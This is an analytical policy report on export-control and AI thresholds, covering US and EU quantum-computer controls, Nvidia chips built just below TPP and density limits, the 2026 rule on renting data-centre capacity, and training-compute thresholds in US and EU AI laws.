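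The missing countries matter because the United States doesn't dominate this trade. The refrigerator list included Finland, where Bluefors, a leading maker, is based, but not France, which also has a manufacturer, CryoConcept. If the list accurately reflected national laws, a Chinese buyer refused in Finland could have tried France.

Governments that copy the US thresholds get licence-free trade, which is a strong incentive to do so. Alavi and Guryanova (2025), in *Regulatory measures on goods and services in the quantum computing industry*, argue that the United States has in effect split the world into four groups and put pressure on other states to match its policy. The rule does treat destinations in four ways: exemption, presumed approval, case-by-case review and presumed denial. But an ally without equivalent measures still has a good chance of a licence, and most other countries can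 at least apply, so Alavi and Guryanova go too far when they write that only countries with such measures may have access to US quantum computers.

### Agreement without Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement would normally have set these thresholds for all its members, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. Russia has blocked new controls there since 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, so states had to adopt the quantum controls separately. US law still requires the government to try to get these items added to the international list.

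The European Union moved more slowly than some of its members. Until late 2025, its shared control list contained only what the international bodies had agreed, and governments that wanted more controls had to act alone. An exporter might therefore need a licence in Germany but not in a neighbouring country within the same single market.

The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) closed many of these gaps from 15 November 2025. It included items that EU members had endorsed but the international bodies could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Quantum computers became entry 4A506. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I* also lists cryogenic electronics, amplifiers, cooling systems and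 wafer probers among the additions, so France now controls cooling systems too.

Slides by the Singapore government describe 4A506 as a control based on qubits and C-NOT error, the two measures BIS uses. Several EU members had already adopted the US figures in their national lists, so the EU figures very likely match too. At least 34 countries have adopted a control on quantum computers, counting all 27 EU members, the United States and the six non-EU partners on BIS's 2024 list.

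Both the exemption and the EU list were still in place in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 740* still included License Exception IEC in August. The EU updated its list again on 20 November. *Check your material master*, from the trade-software company AEB, includes a summary of the changes that mentions semiconductor equipment, electronic components and special materials, but not quantum computers.

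The quantum controls show that governments can agree on a numerical limit even when one member of the official body objects. Agreement was easier than it would be for AI, though, because few companies were exporting large quantum computers, so a government gave up little by restricting them.

### Foreign staff

BIS was much more lenient about people than about machines. The deemed-export rules normally require licences for a laboratory's foreign staff, but the 2024 rule removes that requirement in stages.

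Staff and contractors who already worked for an employer on 6 September 2024 need no licence, even for later versions of the same technology, and neither do most foreign nationals hired since. New staff would need one only if their latest citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS issued a general licence for this group, which employers can use without applying. It does not cover people on US lists of prohibited parties.

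In exchange, employers must report to BIS every year, describing the technology they shared and giving the same personal details that a licence application would contain. When such an employee leaves, the employer has 30 days to report it and must say, if known, whether the person is going to work in a D:1 or D:5 country. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on an individual whose access concerns it.

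The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that quantum computing has too few experts, that companies everywhere compete for them, and that more than half of the quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents. It wrote that requiring licences for staff from D:1 and D:5 countries would be "devastating" to progress in the field. The same rule is stricter about an advanced type of transistor, for which the general licence for staff from those countries covers only people already in their jobs.

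The obvious objection is that an engineer can take home knowledge that is more useful than a refrigerator. Taking controlled technology abroad still requires a licence, but officials can't easily police what someone remembers. However, a strict rule could have pushed the same engineers to leave for laboratories abroad, and the United States would have lost their work and the ability to monitor it. BIS had evidence that American laboratories depended on foreign staff, but it offered none on how much knowledge leaks through them. Its choice was therefore reasonable but partly a guess.

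Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, said in *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024) that BIS was keeping the status quo while it gathered information, and would almost certainly decide in a year or so whether to change it. The rule's licences for transistor technology do not cover people who work for companies with headquarters in D:1 or D:5 countries. Zhang reports that the quantum exemption has the same restriction, but the rule does not apply it to the quantum licence.

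### What the rule has done so far

The rule's clearest effect is on other governments. The number of exempt partners rose from seven to fourteen in three months, and the EU-wide control followed about a year later. The rule was not the only cause, because several governments had adopted the same figures first.

The burden on companies is harder to judge. BIS estimated that the whole 2024 rule, including its controls on chip-making equipment and metal 3D printers, would add 800 submissions to its paperwork. It also estimates that a licence application takes 29.6 minutes, so if all 800 were applications, they would take about 395 hours in total. This covers only the time spent on forms and leaves out the work of finding out whether a product needs a licence at all, which for a quantum computer includes measuring the error rate.

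Carl Williams, a consultant who used to work at the US standards institute NIST, told Zhang that small companies would feel the burden most. He said that about half of the field's technical workers are foreign, with the largest group from China. A start-up that wants to hire these workers needs export-control expertise, and many start-ups have no lawyer of their own. Williams still called the rule good news compared with what BIS could have done. Kate Timmerman, head of the Chicago Quantum Exchange, was more positive and said that the controls would not hold back research in the United States or with foreign partners. Both spoke within weeks of the announcement and were predicting the rule's effects.

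BIS put the rule into force and then asked for comments under docket BIS-2024-0020. It asked how many employees would need licences if the general licence ended, and whether companies would then put their laboratories elsewhere. The answers are useful, but they come from companies that a stricter rule would burden.

The rule's main purpose was to slow down rivals. The strongest claims made for the rule are about this effect, but they have the weakest evidence. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that common controls make it "significantly more difficult" for adversaries to develop and deploy the technology, but he gave no measurement. Testing the claim would require knowing which parts Chinese laboratories bought abroad before 2024, how many of those sales stopped, and how long Chinese suppliers took to supply replacements.

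Alavi and Guryanova see the opposite danger. They argue that US policy forces China to seek technological independence, and that China has responded with its own export controls, using its position as a major supplier of raw materials and rare earths. Its latest trade law also cites national security as a ground for controlling its quantum industry. Both authors work at QuantumBasel in Switzerland, which was not on BIS's exemption list in December 2024, so they have seen the system from outside. Their description of the trade conflict is fair, but the quantum rule can't have started it, because China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, more than a year earlier.

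China was already paying for its own quantum industry before the rule, so its spending doesn't show what effect the controls have had either. Alavi and Guryanova put its public investment in quantum technology at more than $15 billion by 2023, out of $42 billion worldwide and almost three times Germany's total. In December 2024, three months after the rule, the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced Tianyan-504, a superconducting computer with 504 qubits. Most of the design work must have been done before the rule, so the machine is poor evidence that the controls failed or that they spurred China on. It shows, however, that China could already build a machine with more than 500 qubits. The US entry would cover a machine of that size if its C-NOT error were 4 × 10⁻³ or less.

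## Limits on AI chips and on rented data-centre capacity

The US limit on AI chips also combines two figures, and BIS has changed it since first setting it in October 2022. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, has repeatedly designed products for China that fall just below the limit. The quantum table is too new to show how sellers respond to such a threshold, so the chip limits are the best guide.

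### How the law measures a chip

The main figure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the limit applies to the one that gives the highest product.

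Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many, so the product is the same. At 64 bits it performs 67 trillion, which gives 4,288, but the law uses the highest result. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

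The speed in the formula is a theoretical peak, calculated from the number of arithmetic units on the chip and how fast they run. This requires no experiment, so TPP avoids most of the trouble with measuring C-NOT error. One possible mistake is to use the 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Nvidia also advertises for the H100. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, whereas BIS uses the lower figure, which assumes no skipping.

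The second figure relates this speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only silicon with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface, counts towards the area used to calculate performance density. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4.

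### The first limit and the chips built below it

Under the October 2022 limit, which did not use density, a chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS evidently set these thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100, then the company's most widely used AI chip, which scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

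The speed of the links between chips matters because large training runs split the calculation across thousands of chips, which keep exchanging results. Slow links leave chips idle until those results arrive.

Nvidia slowed the links on its chips without changing their arithmetic speed. The A800, which appeared about a month after the rule, was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800's arithmetic was more than three times as fast as the threshold, but it needed no licence because its links were too slow to meet the rule's other condition.

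The slower links between chips turned out to be tolerable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and that the main phase took less than two months. Its engineers had put a lot of work into keeping the chips computing while data moved between them, so that the slower links caused less delay.

The 2022 rule failed because it covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by giving up whichever one mattered less. The quantum table has the same structure. The maker of a 100-qubit machine with a C-NOT error of 9 × 10⁻⁴ could, in principle, make its gates slightly worse and export it freely. This would harm the product more than Nvidia's change did, since bad gates spoil every calculation, while slow links mainly affect customers who combine many chips. The quantum table also covers machines with higher error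 rates as the number of qubits rises, and from 2,000 qubits it covers them regardless of error rate.

### The 2023 table

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on links between chips and added a measure of performance density. Its limits now form a stepped table based on total performance and performance density, the closest match in AI policy to the quantum table.

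| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Chips in 3A090.b are controlled less strictly, and exporters could send some of them to China after notifying BIS in advance. The table is also more lenient on chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The figures for 3A090.a were still in force in 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access builds on the same entry.

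The top line has no second condition, so manufacturers can no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links. The density thresholds address a different workaround, in which a manufacturer sells several small chips that together match a controlled one. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. If Nvidia cut the design into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583, just under the 1,600 at which the table begins. Ten chips need more packaging, wiring and power than one, so this would be expensive for the buyer, but the table wouldn't prevent it.

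The 3A090.a limits of 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for performance density again seem to come from the A100. The chip has a TPP of 4,992, and its 826 mm² die gives it a density of 6.04, so it is slightly above both limits. If this inference from the arithmetic is right, BIS set the limits by looking at a product it wanted to cover, not by working out how much computing power is dangerous.

Sellers continued to design chips to fall below the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285. The company soon offered a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,710.

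### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. That is about 1% below 2,400, where the third line of the table starts. The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 but with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its density is therefore 2.9, below the 3.2 in the fourth line.

Die size is a strange reason for a chip to escape control. If Nvidia had fitted the same TPP onto a die half as large, the density would have been 5.8 and the H20 would have needed a licence. The density limit therefore gives sellers a reason to make dies larger than necessary. The quantum rule can similarly give a seller a reason to leave bad connections in a machine.

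Nvidia gave the H20 very good memory, which the table doesn't measure at all.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

Memory speed matters most when a trained model generates text. To produce each token for a single user, the chip must read all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster at this task, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. When a chip serves many users at once, it reads the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic speed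 becomes the main limit again.

A chip far below the threshold for training could be excellent for running models. It could also help with training, because developers now improve models partly by having them write many answers and rewarding the good ones.

### Decisions about the H20 and H200

In April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. They imposed the requirement by letter, without changing the published control thresholds. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

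The government reversed itself within months. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200's TPP is almost seven times that of the H20.

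In January 2026, BIS put the new policy into a regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that BIS again chose its figures with particular products in mind.

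The exporter must also meet several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A qualified independent laboratory must review each shipment before it leaves the United States. The quantum rule requires no such review, even though an outside test would be much more useful for C-NOT error than for a figure that anyone can read off a data sheet.

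The cap on shipments is set as a share of American sales, so it rises automatically as the industry grows. It also limits the total number of chips, which limits on individual chips cannot do. IFP, a US think tank, reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia's reported stock was 700,000. It estimates that the orders' combined computing power roughly equals that of one laboratory the size of OpenAI. It also argues that making an H200 for export uses capacity that could have produced 1.7 times as much processing performance in newer B200 chips.

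The threshold of 4,800 did not change throughout this period. A Chinese buyer seeking a chip that crossed it faced near-certain refusal in 2024 but had a reasonable chance of approval in 2026. Anyone who uses the chip limits as a model for AI training should distinguish the threshold from the policy attached to it, because a government can reverse the policy without changing the threshold.

### Renting instead of buying

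A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent them. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. BIS also held that no export occurred when a foreign user remotely ran software on an American server but could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

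In 2009 it was sensible to read export controls as not covering rented computing. The controls dealt with things that a recipient could keep, study or pass on, and a customer who rents a computer keeps only the results. But in AI the results can be what matters most, because a company that rents ten thousand chips for three months can leave with the weights of a finished model.

The rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it a "logical extension of existing controls", because a company headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive the chips, even at a site in another country. Before the rule, that company could rent the same chips at a neighbouring data centre without a licence.

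BIS applied the licence requirement to the chips and did not declare that renting capacity is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, or with an ultimate parent there. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also expects data centres and exporters to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

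The restriction is aimed at customers from countries under a US arms embargo who rent chips elsewhere, so it applies wherever the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries, which would leave out most of what the rule is for.

Several details make the requirement harder to avoid:

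- A change of use counts. If a data centre in Malaysia imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that stage, as Morrison Foerster explains, even if its present owner took no part in the original export.
- US export law normally ignores foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content. That allowance doesn't apply here.
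- Linked data centres count together. These are sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as one. Two linked sites that each provide 500 H100s to Chinese companies supply about 15.8 million aggregate TPP and exceed the threshold, though each has only 7.9 million.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so exceeding the threshold requires a licence but is not automatically prohibited.

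The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

The controls still leave a large gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The licence requirement applies to exports, and a chip that stays in the United States is never exported.

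### The exception for recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media feed shows each user, are exempt. They can use thousands of chips, but BIS wrote that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models.

Like the exclusion of annealers from the quantum rule, the exception leaves out a use that officials don't fear. An inspector can tell an annealer from a gate-based machine by examining it, but the same chip can recommend videos or train a language model, and its TPP is the same either way. To rely on the exception, the owner of the data centre has to know what its customer is running, which the customer may regard as a trade secret. The two uses are also becoming harder to tell apart, because some companies now build recommenders from the same kind of model that writes text.

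### Where 12,000,000 comes from

BIS says the threshold is meant to stop companies from Macau and the D:5 countries from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced AI models. The harms it lists include better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. This is more explanation than BIS gave for the 34-qubit limit, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold at 12,000,000 or any other number.

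The 12 million figure equals the combined TPP of exactly 2,500 chips at 4,800 each, the lowest TPP at which a chip needs a licence regardless of density. It also equals the combined TPP of exactly 200 of the processors in Nvidia's GB300 racks, at 60,000 each. Either could be the origin of the figure, but both matches may be coincidences, since 12 million divides evenly by many numbers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had counted capacity in this way before. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without counting against that allowance. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals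 it. The new threshold is less than half of the old limit for small buyers, though it applies to a more suspect group of customers.

The threshold of 12,000,000 is very low by industry standards. It equals about 758 H100s, and three GB300 racks, with 72 processors each, would exceed it. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts operating capacity at the start of 2026 at the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s in Europe and 1.4 million in the United States. The American figure is hard to reconcile with IFP's estimate that two million H200s would equip a single laboratory, so it probably omits a lot of capacity. Either way, the threshold is less than 0.1 per cent of what American companies have.

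The low figure makes sense as a trigger because officials learn about a Chinese customer's plans while they are still small and can approve the harmless ones. It would make much less sense as a cap, because in January the same government was ready to consider sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China.

### Objections from industry

Johnson reports that BIS put the 132-page rule into force without first asking for comments, under a 2018 law that allows this. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres with existing Chinese customers must have their licences four weeks after that, so BIS will have little time to change the parts of the rule that affect them.

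The rule's origin also caused surprise, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This may make it harder for companies to find the official who can explain the number, though it isn't evidence that the number is wrong.

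Morrison Foerster says companies should raise the threshold and the counting of linked sites. Cloud providers routinely connect their sites, so a provider's small groups of Chinese customers in ten places may count as one large group. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves these customers from the rest. Doing so would cost money but make the limit easier to check.

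The rule's treatment of past business is more contentious. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions bought chips and signed long contracts believing that renting was not controlled. BIS's point about extending existing controls is a good answer to the complaint that the rule is arbitrary, because it was odd to forbid selling the chips but allow renting them out, but it is a weaker answer to operators that followed the agency's own published advice.

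*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that the company warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that, a week before the rule, Nvidia was already requiring overseas cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. If that quota refers to capacity, a partner with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the amount at which BIS now requires a licence.

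The effects went beyond Chinese tenants. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. All of this happened within about two weeks. These reactions show that companies took the rule seriously, but they do not yet show whether Chinese developers have less computing power as a result.

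Earlier objections had mixed results. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, commented on the density limits in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), after BIS had put them into force, and BIS kept them. Its *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) criticized the worldwide licensing system as complex and impractical, and a month later BIS announced that it would not enforce the system. Foreign governments had also protested and a new administration was in office, so the decision can't be credited to the association alone.

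### From capacity to training compute

A limit in aggregate TPP says nothing directly about the size of a training run. The conversion needs three further figures:

Training compute in FLOP = (aggregate TPP × 10¹² ÷ bit length) × utilisation × seconds

A data centre exactly at the threshold that trains with 16-bit numbers has a theoretical peak of 12,000,000 × 10¹² ÷ 16, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the run achieves 40% of this peak, the chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they complete 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold that BIS proposed for training runs in 2024.

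| Bit length | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | Years to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 10.6 |
| 8 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 |
| 4 | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 |

The table assumes that one customer uses all the capacity for a single run, without interruption, and that utilisation is 40% throughout. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, so the figure is realistic for 16-bit work. It is probably too high for the lower rows, because the time chips spend waiting for data doesn't fall as much as the time they spend on arithmetic.

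Two customers at the same legal limit can also have quite different abilities to train a model, depending on which chips they use. The first two rows hold for H100s, which have the same TPP at 8 and 16 bits but can't do 4-bit arithmetic. A GB300 processor has a TPP of 60,000, calculated at 4 bits, but the same calculation at 16 bits gives only 40,000. A data centre that reaches the threshold with 200 GB300s therefore has a third less 16-bit speed than one that reaches it with 758 H100s.

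The main training phase of DeepSeek's V3, one of the best openly available models when it came out, took about 2.7 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At six FLOP per weight per token, training the 37 billion weights that the model uses for each token on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips add up to 32 million aggregate TPP, so a Chinese company could rent them today only from a data centre with a licence. Renting 758 chips would not require a licence. If the smaller group ran equally well, the same work would take about 146 days instead of 54, a delay of about three months.

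The delay becomes prohibitive for larger runs. Finishing 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, takes about 514 million aggregate TPP, or about 32,500 H100s. This is 43 times the threshold.

Capacity is a more natural measure for running models than for training them, because users of a finished model want output per second. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At a tenth of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips at the threshold could produce 375,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,500 copies of the model to write 50 tokens a second each. A regulator worried about large numbers of AI agents working at once could limit that directly by capping aggregate TPP.

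A capacity limit restricts the speed of training, but it restricts the total compute only if the length of a run is also limited. If no run lasted longer than a year, 12,000,000 aggregate TPP would amount to a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 bits. The rule sets no such period, so a customer who rented 758 H100s in early 2027 and kept a single run going could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2037 without ever exceeding the threshold. Commercial pressure somewhat discourages such long runs, because a developer who spends years on one will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. That pressure comes from the market rather than the rule, and its strength changes with the pace of progress.

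## Limits on the total computation of a training run

Several laws set a threshold on the total computation of a training run, most of them at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that passes any of these thresholds has to report, test or publish something, but no law in the United States or the European Union forbids a run because it is too large.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can estimate training compute from the model or from the machines. For a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, the first estimate is:

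Training compute = 6 × weights × training tokens

The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same formula as an example in its January 2025 rule on AI exports.

The second estimate ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, to apply both formulas. The model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation the second formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

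The two estimates differ by about 16%. The first formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, chip-hours can include restarts and later fine-tuning, and 40% is only a rounded average. The difference has no legal effect here, because both estimates are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American threshold of 10²⁶. But if the first method gave 9 × 10²⁵ for a run, the same difference would bring the second estimate to 1.04 × 10²⁶, which is above the American threshold.

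Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, and the smaller number is the one to use in the formula. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴, and would wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

### What happens above each threshold

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
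|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting proposal, 2024 | 10²⁶ | Quarterly reports | Not final when the order ended |
| ECCN 4E091, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Licence to export closed model weights | Removed in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, risk reduction | In force |
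| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | Federal testing before release | Bill before Congress |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made 10²⁶ operations the standard American threshold, without explaining the figure. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In September 2024, BIS proposed making the order's reporting requirement a regular one. According to Morrison Foerster, developers would have had to report current and planned training, who owned the model weights, how developers protected the weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump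 revoked the order before BIS finalized the proposal.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying such risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later.

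California places lighter requirements on companies that train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a company must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law therefore uses two figures, as the quantum rule does, but the second measures the company's revenue rather than how good the model is. A company with less revenue can therefore have fewer duties even if its model is more dangerous. This matters less because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour, and few poor companies have that much money.

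New York's law was amended to be close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives 15 days. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025 is much stricter than either law. It would bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million a day if they didn't comply. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

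### The export control on model weights

ECCN 4E091, part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was the only US export control with a threshold based on training compute. It required a licence to send a model's unpublished weights to any other country if training the model had taken 10²⁶ operations or more.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and noted that developers fix a compute budget before they start. It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. First, models below it were already stored worldwide and foreign developers had their own, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Second, government experts agreed that the next generation of models, at about 10²⁶, would make activities such as building weapons of mass destruction significantly easier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold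 New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts the threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models then, so the control covered no existing model.

BIS justified the first step of the quantum table in a similar way, also referring to a near-term generation of machines. In both cases, officials set the threshold a little beyond what already existed. For AI, they at least named the harm they expected at that level, though they published no test results linking it to 10²⁶ operations in particular.

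BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to applications from anywhere except the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of Western Europe. Companies headquartered in those places could have used an exception to store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. The policy was this strict because a thief who copies a set of weights once can share it without limit, whereas diverting a chip gives the recipient only that chip.

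BIS exempted published weights from the licence requirement. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the moment, the benefits to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. That was a fair reading of the market in January 2025, but the exemption had no upper limit on training compute. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil could have posted them online without one, where anyone, including the bank, could download them.

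The best open-weight model could also raise the threshold for closed ones. The entry exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. If matching it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, developers could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. BIS added that this number should not fall when methods improved, so that developers could rely on an exemption once they had it. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the 10²⁶ figure over time too.

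The control extended to weights that foreign companies produced abroad if they trained the model on chips subject to US export law. Nearly all advanced chips depend on some American technology, so few large closed models would have been exempt. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it or that foreign developers would learn that the United States claimed authority over their work.

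#### The product of a run

Despite this reach, 4E091 controlled the weights that a training run produced and did not restrict the run itself. A company could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in Texas and use it there without a licence. It could also sell access to the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restriction on customers querying a model. It needed a licence only to send the weights abroad or share them with certain foreign nationals in the United States. Even then, most employees of companies from the United States and the partner countries were exempt.

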